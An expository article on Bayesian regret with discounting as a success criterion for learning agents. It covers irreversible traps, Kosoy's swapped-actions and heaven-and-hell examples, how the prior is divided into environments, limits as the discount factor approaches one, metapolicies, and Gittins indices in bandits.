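# Bayesian regret with discounting as a success criterion for learning agents

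## Regret and irreversible loss

Bayesian regret is the average loss an agent suffers from not knowing its environment. The average covers all the environments the agent might be in, weighted by their probabilities. In one strand of learning theory, an agent is successful if this average goes to zero as the agent plans further and further ahead. The idea comes from the theory of reinforcement learning, which studies systems that learn from rewards how to act. In that theory, mistakes are usually a necessary part of gaining information, and a long-lived agent can make many of them and still do well. However, some mistakes do damage that no later action can repair, and these need more careful treatment in the theory.

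### Agents, environments and beliefs

An agent is a system that takes one action at each step. After each action, its environment produces an observation and a reward, a number that scores the result. Rewards here always lie between 0 and 1. Murphy's book-length survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the agent's task as choosing a policy, a rule that maps what the agent has seen so far to its next action, or to a probability for each action. The best policy has the highest expected total reward.

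In the most general sense, an environment is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward after any history of actions and observations. Most theorems concern a narrower kind, the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the agent sees the state of the world and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a finite MDP, which consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a starting state, a table of transition probabilities and a reward for each state. A maze in which the agent sees only the stretch of corridor ahead doesn't fit this definition, because two different places can look the same. A simple case that does fit is the multi-armed bandit, an MDP with a single state. The agent picks one of several "arms" (the name comes from slot machines), each of which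 gives rewards at its own unknown rate, and the agent's choices don't affect the arms' future rewards.

An agent that knew its environment could in principle compute the best policy, though the computation may be enormous. An agent that does not know its environment can start from a prior, a probability distribution over environments. After each observation, it uses Bayes' rule to update the prior to a posterior. It multiplies the weight of each environment by the probability of the observation in that environment, then rescales the weights so that they sum to one. Suppose an agent considers two bandits equally likely, and the first arm pays out with probability 0.8 in one and 0.2 in the other. After one payout from that arm, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. After a second, they are about 0.94 and 0.06.

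### Value and regret

Rewards may keep arriving forever, so the theory usually adds them up using a discount factor γ, a number below one. A reward n steps ahead is multiplied by γⁿ. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that takes 15 steps to reach is worth 0.86, and one that takes 17 steps is worth 0.84. One can also read γ as the probability that the interaction continues after each step, since the discounted sum equals what an agent would expect to collect if every step had a 1−γ chance of being the last. Such an agent lasts about 1/(1−γ) steps on average. This number is called the effective horizon, and it is roughly how many steps matter to the agent. At γ = 0.95 the horizon is 20 steps (two seconds, if a step takes a tenth of a second), and at γ = 0.999 it is 1,000.

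An endless stream of rewards of 1 has a discounted sum of 1/(1−γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches one. To compare agents with different horizons one multiplies by 1−γ. The normalised value of a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on is then

(1−γ) Σ γⁿrₙ = (1−γ)(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …),

and it lies between 0 and 1, whatever the discount factor. The normalised value of a policy in an environment is the expectation of this quantity when the policy runs there. Regret is the normalised value of the best policy for that environment minus the normalised value of the agent's policy.

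With γ = 0.9, an agent that receives rewards of 1, 0, 1 and then nothing more has a discounted sum of 1 + 0 + 0.81 = 1.81. Multiplying by 1 − γ gives a normalised value of 0.181. If the best policy for the same environment would have received 1, 1, 1 and then nothing more, its normalised value is 0.1 × 2.71 = 0.271, and the agent's regret is 0.09. This is the weight, (1−γ)γ, of the one reward the agent missed, at the second step. Missing the same reward adds only 0.0099 to regret at γ = 0.99 and about 0.001 at γ = 0.999, because a longer horizon spreads the weight over more rewards.

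The benchmark in this definition is a policy that is optimal for the environment from the first step, as if the agent already knew which environment it was in. A poor environment therefore causes no regret by itself. If the highest achievable return is 0.2, an agent that collects 0.2 has zero regret.

Much of the literature omits the discount and adds up the rewards lost over the first m steps. This sum is called cumulative regret, and it is usually required to be sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than m, so the loss per step goes to zero. Well-known bandit algorithms achieve this. Jan Leike's thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a lower bound of order √(km) on the worst-case cumulative regret for k arms. The discounted criterion, that regret should go to zero as γ approaches one, is similar, but it lengthens the agent's horizon instead of increasing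 the number of steps.

### Traps

As the horizon grows, a missed reward matters less, and so does a much larger mistake, provided the agent can get back to where it would have been. Losing k steps' worth of rewards reduces normalised value by at most 1−γᵏ. For k = 1,000, this bound is 63 per cent of the maximum value at γ = 0.999, but only 1 per cent at γ = 0.99999.

A trap is a state in which the agent permanently loses a fixed share of normalised value, and a longer horizon does not shrink the loss. Kosoy defines this precisely for finite MDPs. Let V⁰(s) be the limit, as γ approaches one, of the best normalised value obtainable from state s, and let Q⁰(s, a) be the same limit for an agent that first takes action a and then acts optimally. Both limits exist when there are finitely many states and actions. Action a is a trap action in state s if Q⁰(s, a) < V⁰(s), meaning that even optimal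 play afterwards cannot recover the loss, however long the horizon.

A trap action can be less severe than death. For example, an action that permanently lowers the agent's reward from 1 to 0.7 per step is a trap action with a loss of 0.3. An action is a trap only if a better one was available, so an agent whose rewards drop permanently to 0 at step ten, whatever it does, has not taken a trap action.

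### Two environments with the actions swapped

Kosoy opens the case for a new kind of regret bound with a small example that shows the basic difficulty. An agent has two actions, a and b. In the first environment, it receives a reward of 1 at every step as long as it takes a. If it ever takes b, it moves permanently to a second state, where every action gives a reward of 0. The second environment is the same except that a and b are swapped. Before its first action, the agent has no evidence about which environment it is in.

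In each environment, the best policy repeats the right action and has a normalised value of 1. Three other policies that an agent might try have the following values, assuming each reward follows the action that earned it.

| Policy | Regret in the first environment | Regret in the second environment |
|---|---|---|
| Always take a | 0 | 1 |
| Always take b | 1 | 0 |
| Toss a fair coin for the first action, then repeat that action | 1/2 | 1/2 |

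No other policy has lower worst-case regret across the two environments than the coin. Let p be the probability that a policy takes a as its first action. In the first environment, the policy falls into the trap with probability 1−p and then collects nothing; otherwise it collects at most 1. Its normalised value is therefore at most p, and its regret is at least 1−p. In the second environment, a leads to the trap instead, so the regret is at least p. The two regrets add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more.

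(In Kosoy's formal definitions the reward belongs to the state, so the agent collects a first reward of 1 before it has acted at all. That reward is safe in both environments, and the bound becomes γ/2, which tends to 1/2 as γ approaches one.)

This argument needs few assumptions. It holds regardless of the agent's computing power, memory or method of learning, because any policy that survives the first step is treated as playing perfectly from then on. A longer horizon does not help either. If both environments have the same prior weight, the average of the two regrets is also at least 1/2, for every policy and every discount factor.

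In the swapped-actions example, the agent learns everything after one step, so the problem is not a failure to learn. It can identify its environment from a reward of 1 or 0, and its posterior then gives that environment a weight of one. The uncertainty is the same in a two-armed bandit where one arm always gives a reward of 1, the other always gives 0, and the agent does not know which is which. The first pull also resolves that uncertainty completely, but an agent that chose wrongly then switches arms, so its regret is 1−γ, the loss from a single step. In the swapped-actions example, an agent that chose wrongly learns which environment it is in only when the loss has already happened, and it can no longer use that knowledge.

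An earlier version of this example appears in Marcus Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. The first action leads either to heaven, with a reward of 1 forever, or to hell, with a reward of 0 forever, and two environments differ in which action leads where. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* calculates that a wrong first choice gives a cumulative regret of m over m steps, which equals all the reward that was available.

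Therefore, no algorithm can guarantee small regret in all environments, or even across some sets of only two. The same is true of any larger set that contains such a pair, including the set of all computable environments. Hutter's AIXI, an idealised agent whose prior covers exactly that set, therefore has no regret bound over it, as Kosoy points out in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of a research programme on the mathematics of intelligent agents.

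An agent cannot avoid regret by declining to choose. If it has a third action, "wait", which gives no reward and no information, it can avoid the trap by waiting forever, but it still has a regret of 1 in both environments. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes the general problem that an untried action might lead to paradise or to disaster, so the agent can neither neglect it nor risk it. Someone must therefore give the agent prior knowledge or help, or assume that it can recover from its mistakes.

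### An agent with one life

Theorists mostly take the last of these options, assuming either that the environment has no traps or that the agent works in episodes and returns to the starting state after each one. With resets, the swapped-actions example becomes harmless because the agent loses one episode, remembers what happened and does well in all the others. Resets are a reasonable assumption for a program that plays a video game ten million times. Kosoy contrasts that case with steering an expensive spacecraft or performing surgery when no simulation captures enough of the physical world for safe training. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards.

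Another response to irreversible loss is to redefine regret by comparing the agent with the best policy from the state it has actually reached, treating its earlier mistakes as given. Hutter considered a measure of this kind for the heaven and hell example, where it counts the fatal first move as one wrong decision instead of the loss of every later reward. He thought this was fairer to an agent that had too little information to choose well. The measure seems right as a judgement of the agent's reasoning but is odd as a judgement of the outcome, because all actions in hell are equally bad, so every action is optimal and the agent scores perfectly from its second step onwards. Plaut and colleagues make this objection to a whole family of guarantees.

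Guarantees of this sort can even favour destruction. Many learning algorithms keep trying random actions to avoid missing something good, and Kosoy observes that such algorithms eventually enter every trap they encounter. Suppose an agent in the first environment has settled on the right action, a, but picks between a and b at random in one step out of a hundred. It then takes b with probability 0.005 per step, and its chance of avoiding the trap for 1,000 steps is about 0.7 per cent. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) gives a similar result for a much wider range of environments. An agent is asymptotically optimal if its behaviour eventually becomes as good as possible from its current situation. Roughly, where destruction is repeatedly possible, an agent that explores enough to meet this standard ends up destroyed or incapacitated. The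 problem can arise even in a bandit if losses are unbounded. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies an agent that has no mentor and for which a single action can carry infinite expected regret, and proves two impossibility results about how far caution is necessary and how far it can help.

Regret as defined above includes the full loss from entering a trap, because its benchmark is the best policy from the first step. No agent can keep this regret small in every environment, so a natural weaker requirement is that it be small on average under a prior. But a small average can hide a large loss in an unlikely environment. If the prior gives the second of Kosoy's environments a weight of 0.01, an agent that always takes action a has an average regret of only 0.01, yet in that environment it enters the trap on its first step. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* contains a similar worry, that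 an agent may do well on average across many possible universes while we only ever observe one. A further question is how likely an agent can still be to destroy itself when its average regret goes to zero as γ approaches one.

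## What averaging over a prior measures

An agent's Bayesian regret depends on both the prior weights and how one divides the agent's uncertainty into separate environments.

### The formal definition

Let w(μ) be the prior weight of environment μ, V*(μ) the normalised value of the best policy for μ, and V(π, μ) the normalised value of policy π in μ. Both values depend on the discount factor, which can stay fixed for now. The Bayesian regret of π is

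BR(π) = Σ w(μ) [V*(μ) − V(π, μ)],

where the sum runs over all environments in the prior. (For a continuous range of environments, an integral replaces the sum.) Splitting the sum in two gives

BR(π) = Σ w(μ)V*(μ) − Σ w(μ)V(π, μ).

The first term does not depend on the policy π. It is the average value of the informed optimum, which is what an agent could expect if someone were going to tell it the environment before its first action. The second term is the expected value of π under the prior. If one policy's Bayesian regret is 0.1 lower than another's, its expected value is exactly 0.1 higher, so the policy with the lowest Bayesian regret is the Bayes-optimal policy. Bongole, Gouverneur and colleagues (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality*, prove the same identity for undiscounted rewards over a finite number of steps. They use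 the term "minimum Bayesian regret" for the lowest level that any policy can reach.

In each of the two environments with the actions swapped, the informed optimum is 1. If the prior gives the first environment a weight of 0.7 and the second 0.3, always taking a has an expected value of 0.7 and a Bayesian regret of 0.3, which is the minimum. Tossing a coin for the first action has an expected value of 0.5 and a Bayesian regret of 0.5. A better policy could remove 0.2 of this regret, but only more information could remove the other 0.3. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) shows that Bayesian regret always splits in this way, into the Bayesian regret of the Bayes-optimal policy and the shortfall from that policy.

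### What the level adds

Someone who only wants to choose a policy can maximise expected value without calculating regret. The level of Bayesian regret is useful for measuring how much expected value a policy loses because the agent doesn't know which environment it is in. A policy with an expected value of 0.6 has a Bayesian regret of 0 if no policy could do better in any of the environments, and of 0.4 if an agent that knew its environment could get 1 in all of them.

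The minimum Bayesian regret can also measure how uncertain the prior is. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) proposes measuring uncertainty by the loss that a decision-maker expects when it acts as well as its beliefs allow. With squared error as the loss, this gives the variance. With regret as the loss and the environment as the unknown, it gives the minimum Bayesian regret. Uncertainty then counts only to the extent that it reduces expected reward. For example, an agent that cannot tell which of a thousand environments it is in has a minimum Bayesian regret of 0 if a single policy is best in all of them.

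How reassuring a low average is depends on where the prior comes from. Kleine Buening and colleagues distinguish a prior that describes the actual distribution of environments from one that describes the agent's beliefs. If a manufacturer sends robots to houses at random, and the prior matches the mix of houses, Bayesian regret is roughly the average loss across the robots. If the prior only describes the agent's beliefs, Bayesian regret is the loss the agent expects. Bickford Smith and colleagues point out that acting optimally given one's beliefs implies nothing about how well those beliefs match reality.

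### A coin inside the environment

Kosoy describes a variant of Hutter's heaven and hell in which one button leads to heaven and another to hell, and the agent can't tell them apart without pressing one. If it waits longer than a minute, it goes to hell, so suppose it presses a button at the first step.

If the prior contains two equally likely environments, one for each arrangement of the buttons, the average informed optimum is 1 and every policy has a Bayesian regret of 1/2, as with the swapped actions.

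Now suppose there is only one environment, and a fair coin inside it decides which button leads to heaven. Even the best policy cannot depend on the coin's outcome, so its value is 1/2. The agent's value is also 1/2, so its regret is 0. Neither button is a trap action, since neither is better than the other.

In both cases, the agent makes the same predictions, has the same reasons for pressing one button or the other, and ends up in hell half the time.

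Bayesian regret depends on how the prior is divided into environments. The agent presses only one button, so it never learns where the other would have led. The prior could therefore just as well contain four equally likely environments, in which each button leads to heaven or hell independently of the other. Either button still leads to heaven with probability 1/2, but an informed agent now reaches heaven in three of the four environments. In the fourth, both buttons lead to hell.

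| How the prior describes the panel | Average informed optimum | Expected value of any policy | Minimum Bayesian regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| One environment with a coin inside | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Four environments, buttons independent | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Two environments, exactly one good button | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

One can do the same with any prior by merging all its environments into a single mixture. In the mixture, the probability of each next observation is the average of the environments' probabilities, weighted by the posterior given the history so far. Every policy has the same expected value in the mixture as under the original prior. But the mixture is one environment, so the Bayes-optimal policy is by definition the best policy for it and has zero regret, as Kosoy points out in the 2023 agenda. After the merger, a policy's regret is what Kleine Buening and colleagues call Bayes-optimal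 regret, its shortfall from the best policy one could choose knowing the prior but not the environment.

Conversely, dividing an environment more finely can raise the minimum Bayesian regret but never lower it, because the extra information cannot make the benchmark perform worse. Requiring Bayesian regret to go to zero therefore means little unless the division is fixed. Otherwise, merging everything into one environment would satisfy the requirement for any prior, including one that contains Kosoy's swapped actions.

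### Ignorance and chance

Statisticians call uncertainty about which hypothesis is true epistemic, and the chance that remains within a hypothesis aleatoric. The benchmark in Bayesian regret is subject to aleatoric uncertainty but not epistemic uncertainty. Kosoy therefore interprets the way Bayesian regret changes with the horizon as the rate at which the agent reduces the epistemic uncertainty that matters to its goals. The agent should eventually learn everything relevant about which hypothesis is true, but it only needs to make good bets about the chance that remains.

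Treating too much of the uncertainty as epistemic makes even an optimal agent appear to perform badly. *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2023) considers a bandit whose first arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8, while a new fair coin toss at each step decides whether the second arm gives 1 or 0. An optimal agent always takes the first arm and averages 0.8 per step. A benchmark that knows each toss in advance takes the second arm whenever it will give 1, and averages 0.9. The optimal agent's normalised regret is 0.1 at every discount factor against this benchmark, but zero against one that knows only the odds. Bayesian regret can therefore fail to shrink even without traps, since nothing in this bandit is irreversible. *Non-Stationary Latent Auto-Regressive Bandits* (2024) describes competing with such a benchmark as unfair, and gives an example in which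 even an agent that knows all the true parameters sometimes picks the wrong arm.

Kosoy uses a password game to motivate a more careful distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. The agent types a string of binary digits, receives a reward of 1 per step once it has typed the right string, and starts again after a wrong one. With 20 digits there are about a million passwords, and an agent that tries them one by one needs about ten million steps on average. At an effective horizon of 100,000 steps, its Bayesian regret is about 0.995. The rules are simple and every mistake is reversible, but the agent can find the password only by brute force. Kosoy suggests treating such information as aleatoric, so that failing to guess it does not count as a failure to learn.

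The agenda uses algorithmic information theory to make this precise. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string can also be described in two parts, a program and an input for that program. The string's sophistication is the length of the shortest program among all two-part descriptions whose total length is within c bits of the Kolmogorov complexity. It measures the structure in the string, and the input holds the random remainder. *Meaningful Information* gives the example of a record of a long series of fair coin tosses, which has about zero sophistication even though its complexity is as high as possible.

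Kosoy proposes applying this to the description of an environment, with the program as its epistemic part and the input as its aleatoric part. In the password game, the rules would go into the program and the password into the input. In the agenda, Kosoy hopes for, but does not prove, a regret bound that grows only polynomially with the amount of structure and exponentially with the amount of random information.

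The proposal is hard to apply to the button panel because a single bit determines which button leads to heaven, while the definition allows a slack of c bits. Kosoy tentatively suggests setting c to the logarithm of the complexity. Kolmogorov complexity also depends on the programming language, by a constant that can easily exceed one bit. The choice of language may therefore determine whether that bit belongs to the program or the input, and so whether the minimum Bayesian regret is 1/2 or 0.

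*Two problems for sophistication* (2015) argues that many existing definitions of sophistication are unsound and that an objective measure may be impossible. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) adds that strings of high sophistication provably exist, but that nobody can point to a specific one.

An older approach, in *Patterns, Types, and Bayesian Learning* (Jackson, Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1997), divides a process into hypotheses according to what an observer could learn. Suppose someone picks a coin of unknown bias and tosses it forever. One could treat the whole process as a single hypothesis, or treat each possible bias as a hypothesis, or treat each infinite sequence of heads and tails as one. The paper sets two conditions for choosing between such divisions. An observer who watches long enough must come to predict as well as someone who knows the true hypothesis, which rules out the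 infinite sequences. Someone who knows the true hypothesis must also gain nothing from past observations when predicting the distant future, which rules out the single hypothesis and leaves only the division by bias. The paper proves that, for a broad class of processes, a division that meets both conditions exists and is essentially unique.

This is probably the best argument for a non-arbitrary line, but the theorem concerns an observer who does not act. To apply it to the panel, one must first fix which button the agent presses. The process is then heaven forever or hell forever, with equal probability. The two conditions require a separate hypothesis for each, even if a coin toss inside the environment determines which occurs, because the result has permanent consequences that the agent soon observes. But the conditions do not settle whether the minimum Bayesian regret is 1/4 or 1/2,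 because the divisions that give those two values differ only in where the other button would have led.

Bayesian regret can also count chance as ignorance, depending on how the hypotheses are defined. Suppose an agent can choose between a safe reward of 0.4 per step and a fair lottery between heaven (1 per step) and hell (0 per step). It should take the lottery, which has an expected value of 0.5 per step. But if each result of the lottery is a separate hypothesis, the benchmark policy takes the lottery only when it leads to heaven and the safe reward otherwise, which averages 0.7. The agent then has a Bayesian regret of 0.2 even though it chose correctly.

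Physics does not obviously help to separate epistemic uncertainty from irreducible randomness. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes that a coin toss becomes more predictable to someone who knows the coin's exact physical state, and concludes that the distinction is unambiguous only within a chosen model. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) separates randomness that is irreducible relative to a model from randomness built into the underlying theory, but the agent's probabilities can be identical in the two cases. It is also not enough to define epistemic uncertainty as whatever more data would remove, because Bickford Smith and colleagues show that what data can remove depends on the loss function, the learning method and the policy that gathers the data. In the panel example, one press removes all the uncertainty, but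 too late to be of use.

So the agent's predictions alone do not determine the division, and we have to choose it for a purpose. For judging safety, it might be sensible to ask what someone could have told the agent before it acted. If an engineer wired the panel and remembers how, the agent lost 1/2 because it lacked a fact the engineer could have given it, but no one could have warned it if the coin lands only after the agent presses. Applying this test, however, requires knowledge about the world that the agent's prior may not contain.

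### Worst-case regret and the worst prior

Worst-case regret uses the maximum over environments instead of the average, so it requires no prior. A policy's worst-case regret equals its highest Bayesian regret under any prior. This is because an average cannot exceed the largest value averaged, and a prior that puts all its weight on the worst environment reaches that value.

A less obvious relation holds when the policy has to come first in one case and the prior in the other. Suppose an adversary picks the prior, and the agent then picks the best policy for it. The adversary can do no more damage this way than by waiting to see the agent's policy and choosing the worst environment, provided the agent may randomise. In symbols,

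min over π of max over μ of [V*(μ) − V(π, μ)] = max over w of min over π of BR(π).

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove this for undiscounted rewards, a fixed number of steps and finitely many MDPs with a known reward function. Bongole and colleagues extend it to continuous states and actions when the set of environments is compact and regret is bounded and varies continuously with the environment. Under these conditions, a bound on the minimum Bayesian regret that holds for every prior also bounds the best achievable worst-case regret. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) calls the prior that maximises the minimum Bayesian regret the least favourable one.

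In the example with swapped actions, let q be the prior weight of the second environment. The minimum Bayesian regret is the smaller of q and 1−q. Its maximum is 1/2, at q = 1/2, which equals the worst-case regret of the agent that tosses a coin. Always taking a is also Bayes-optimal under that prior, but its worst-case regret is 1. The minimum Bayesian regret under the worst prior has to equal the lowest achievable worst-case regret, but a policy that is optimal for that prior can still have very high regret in one environment.

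The worst prior need not be uniform. Suppose the wrong first action causes a regret of 1 in the first environment but only 0.25 in the second. Always taking a then has a Bayesian regret of 0.25q, and always taking b has 1−q. The smaller of these is largest at q = 0.8, where both are 0.2, so the worst prior puts most of its weight on the second environment, where a mistake causes less regret. An agent that takes a with probability 0.8 has a regret of 0.2 in each environment. In the experiments of Kleine Buening and colleagues, the worst prior also varied with the problem, and policies designed for it were more robust than policies designed for a uniform prior. They use regret instead of value because an adversary minimising value could choose an environment in which every reward is zero.

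Worst-case regret still depends on the list of environments. On the button panel, the lowest achievable worst-case regret is 0 for the single environment with a coin inside and 1/2 for the two environments with one good button each. Adding the two environments in which both buttons lead to the same place leaves worst-case regret at 1/2, but lowers the minimum Bayesian regret under equal weights to 1/4.

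## Letting the discount factor approach one

Even with a fixed division into environments, Bayesian regret depends on the discount factor γ, and it is hard to say how much regret is too much at any single value of γ. Consider a two-armed bandit in which one arm always pays and the other never does. If each arm is equally likely to be the one that pays, no policy can bring Bayesian regret below (1−γ)/2. This bound is 0.05 at γ = 0.9 and 0.005 at γ = 0.99, so an agent that learns as fast as possible would fail a threshold of 0.01 at the first value and pass it at the second. Letting γ approach one removes the need for a threshold, because the test is then whether regret goes to zero.

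### The effective horizon

The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), sets the timescale over which the weights decay, but rewards beyond it still count. At γ = 0.99, the first 100 rewards carry 63 per cent of the total weight and the first 300 carry 95 per cent. At γ = 0.9999, the first 10,000 and the first 30,000 carry the same shares. One could instead count the first t rewards equally and ignore the rest. Kosoy considers the choice between these weightings inessential, because the limit theorems are about the same either way.

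Suppose the best policy earns 1 at every step. The table gives the regret of three agents that fall short of it in different ways.

| What the agent does | Regret at γ = 0.99 | Regret at γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|
| Earns nothing for 100 steps, then acts perfectly | 0.634 | 0.010 |
| Enters a trap on its first step and earns nothing again | 1 | 1 |
| Acts perfectly for 100 steps, then enters the trap | 0.366 | 0.990 |

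At γ = 0.99, a 100-step mistake costs almost two thirds of the achievable value. It even looks worse than permanent ruin after step 100, since most of the weight lies on the steps before the ruin. At γ = 0.9999, the same mistake costs 1 per cent and the ruin costs 99. The order changes at an effective horizon of about 145 steps. (Destruction far beyond the horizon still costs almost nothing, which matters for what the criterion implies about catastrophe.)

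For finite MDPs, Kosoy gives a general estimate of how much value an agent can lose through a recoverable mistake. The loss is at most about (1−γ)D, where D is the steepest slope of the best normalised value as a function of the discount factor, taken over all states and all discount factors between γ and one. A recoverable mistake leaves the limiting value unchanged, so the best values before and after it meet as γ approaches one, and the slope limits how far apart they can be before that. For example, from a state 100 unrewarded steps away from a reward of 1 per step, the best value is γ¹⁰⁰. Its slope is at most 100, so the estimate is 100(1−γ). This is 0.01 at γ = 0.9999, close to the true loss, but at γ = 0.99 it is 1, which is too large to be informative.

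As its horizon grows, an agent can make more recoverable mistakes and still lose a smaller share of value, provided that the total time those mistakes waste grows more slowly than the horizon. If it spends 100 steps learning at a horizon of 10,000 and 1,000 steps at a horizon of a million, the share it loses falls from about 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

### Three limits

Theorists study learning agents in several different limits, and an agent can do well in one and badly in another.

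Asymptotic optimality holds γ fixed and lets time go to infinity, so what happens in any finite opening period doesn't count. With γ = 0.99, an agent could spend its first 1,000 steps on experiments that earn nothing, act perfectly afterwards and still be asymptotically optimal. Its normalised value from the start would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004 out of 1. Kosoy rejects the standard because an agent that only has to become optimal eventually may give up most of its utility before it does.

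Blackwell optimality concerns γ approaching one in an environment the agent already knows. In every finite MDP, each state's optimal actions stay the same for all discount factors above some threshold below one. Suppose an agent can collect 0.5 per step forever, or take a road of ten unrewarded steps that leads to 1 per step forever. The road is better when γ¹⁰ exceeds 0.5, or γ exceeds about 0.933, which is an effective horizon of about 15 steps. Raising γ further doesn't change the choice. The agent has nothing to learn here, so the limit only determines how it weighs near rewards against distant ones.

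Vanishing regret is a slightly weaker requirement than Blackwell optimality. Suppose a second road leads to the same place in 12 steps instead of 10. A Blackwell-optimal agent never takes it, because γ¹² is less than γ¹⁰ at every discount factor. But the regret from taking it is only 0.0002 at γ = 0.9999 and goes to zero as γ approaches one, because the longer road wastes two steps but is not a trap.

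This criterion evaluates an agent's Bayesian regret in an unknown environment as the discount factor γ approaches one. Unlike asymptotic optimality, it includes every reward from the beginning. Regret goes to zero only if the agent learns what it needs in a vanishing fraction of its horizon and the probability of a permanent loss also goes to zero.

The Blackwell thresholds still matter as γ approaches one. Kosoy's main theorem covers a finite set of MDPs and assumes that γ is above all of their thresholds. An infinite set may have no such γ. For example, if the road in the nth environment is n steps long, the threshold there is 0.5 to the power 1/n. These thresholds get arbitrarily close to one as n grows, so no γ below one is above all of them.

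### Fixed policies and metapolicies

The agent's policy may change with the horizon. A metapolicy is a family of policies, one for each discount factor γ, and its regret at γ is the regret of the policy it assigns to that γ. A fixed policy uses the same rule for every horizon, and computer scientists call such a rule "anytime".

The difference between a fixed policy and a metapolicy, which chooses a policy for each γ, can matter even when the agent knows its environment. Suppose a machine gives no reward while it charges. After n steps of charging, the agent can switch it on permanently, and it then gives a reward of 1−1/n per step. At γ = 0.9999, the best choice is to charge for about 100 steps, which gives a value of about 0.98. As γ approaches one, the best charging time keeps growing and the best value approaches 1. An agent that always charges for 100 steps never gets a value above 0.99,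 and an agent that never switches the machine on gets zero. No fixed policy has vanishing regret here, but the metapolicy that picks the best charging time for each γ has zero regret. The example needs infinitely many states, because in a known finite MDP a Blackwell-optimal policy is a fixed policy that is optimal for every γ above some threshold.

Suppose a fixed policy enters a trap early on with probability p and earns nothing afterwards. Over t steps, it loses about t steps of reward with probability p, so its cumulative regret is of order pt, and its loss per step stays near p however long the horizon.

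One critic used this reasoning to object to Kosoy's results on agents that can hand over actions to an advisor. The advisor prefers better actions but gives every action some probability, including fatal ones. An agent that relies on it could therefore end up in a trap, and the critic concluded that cumulative regret must grow linearly. Kosoy replied that this would be true of a fixed policy, but that the results concern metapolicies, in which the agent and the advisor both adjust to the horizon t. The probability of entering a trap is then a function p(t), and if it goes to zero, the expected loss of roughly p(t)·t grows more slowly than t. For example, if p(t) is 1/√t, the expected loss is about 100 steps of reward at a horizon of 10,000 and 1,000 steps at a horizon of a million, so its share of the horizon falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The reply depends on the strong assumption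 that the advisor becomes more careful as there is more to lose.

An agent can sometimes reduce p(t) without an advisor if it has a safe way to gather evidence. For example, suppose the two environments with swapped actions also have a third action, "inspect", which earns nothing and gives a reading of which of the other two is safe. Each reading is correct with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The agent inspects until the readings for one action outnumber those for the other by k, then takes that action forever. Each reading changes the odds by a factor of four, so the agent chooses wrongly with probability 1/(4ᵏ+1).

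| Required lead k | Probability of the trap | Average number of inspections | Regret at γ = 0.99 | Regret at γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.015 | 4.8 | 0.062 | 0.016 |
| 7 | 0.00006 | 11.7 | 0.110 | 0.0012 |

A lead of 3 is better at the shorter horizon, where each inspection adds more regret, and a lead of 7 is better at the longer one. If the agent always uses a lead of 3, its regret never falls below 0.015. No other fixed policy's regret goes to zero in both environments either. A finite number of readings never rules out either environment, so a policy that ever stops inspecting has a fixed positive probability of entering the trap in at least one of them, while a policy that never stops has a regret of 1. A metapolicy can instead raise the required lead by one each time the horizon quadruples. Then p(t)·t stays roughly constant, the number of inspections grows only with the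 logarithm of the horizon, and regret goes to zero in both environments. Without inspections, a metapolicy would not help, because the agent's first action would be a blind guess at every horizon.

Kosoy's algorithm is also a metapolicy. It works in intervals whose length should grow as (1−γ)^(−1/4), and it discards hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold that should shrink as (1−γ)^(1/4). If the horizon is 10,000 times longer, the intervals are ten times longer and the threshold is a tenth as high. Someone must therefore choose the horizon in advance, and running the agent for longer doesn't by itself improve the guarantee.

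*Optimistic Gittins Indices* (Farias and Gutin, 2022) describes a "doubling trick" that gets around this for bandits. The agent follows a policy designed for a horizon of T for the first T steps, then one designed for 2T for the next 2T steps, then one for 4T, and so on. The result is a fixed policy that does well at any sufficiently long horizon. But the trick doesn't generally work when there are traps. In the inspection example, an agent that starts with a required lead of 3 has already accepted a 1.5 per cent chance of ruin, and being more cautious in later stages can't reduce it.

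### Bandits with a discount factor near one

Bandits have no traps, and theorists worked out how Bayesian agents behave in them as γ approaches one long before anyone proposed the present criterion. When the arms are independent, the Bayes-optimal agent computes a number for each arm, the Gittins index, from its beliefs about that arm alone, and pulls the arm with the highest index. The index is the constant reward per step that would make the agent indifferent between taking that reward forever and pulling the arm with the option to switch to the constant reward later.

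Consider an untried arm that pays 1 at every step with probability 0.01 and otherwise always pays 0. One pull shows which kind it is. A good arm is worth a normalised value of 1, and after a bad pull the agent switches to the constant λ. The agent is therefore indifferent when

λ = 0.01 + 0.99γλ, which gives λ = 0.01/(1 − 0.99γ).

The index is 0.09 at γ = 0.9, 0.50 at γ = 0.99 and 0.99 at γ = 0.9999. The agent's beliefs about the arm are the same in each case, but a more patient agent has more time to benefit from a lucky discovery.

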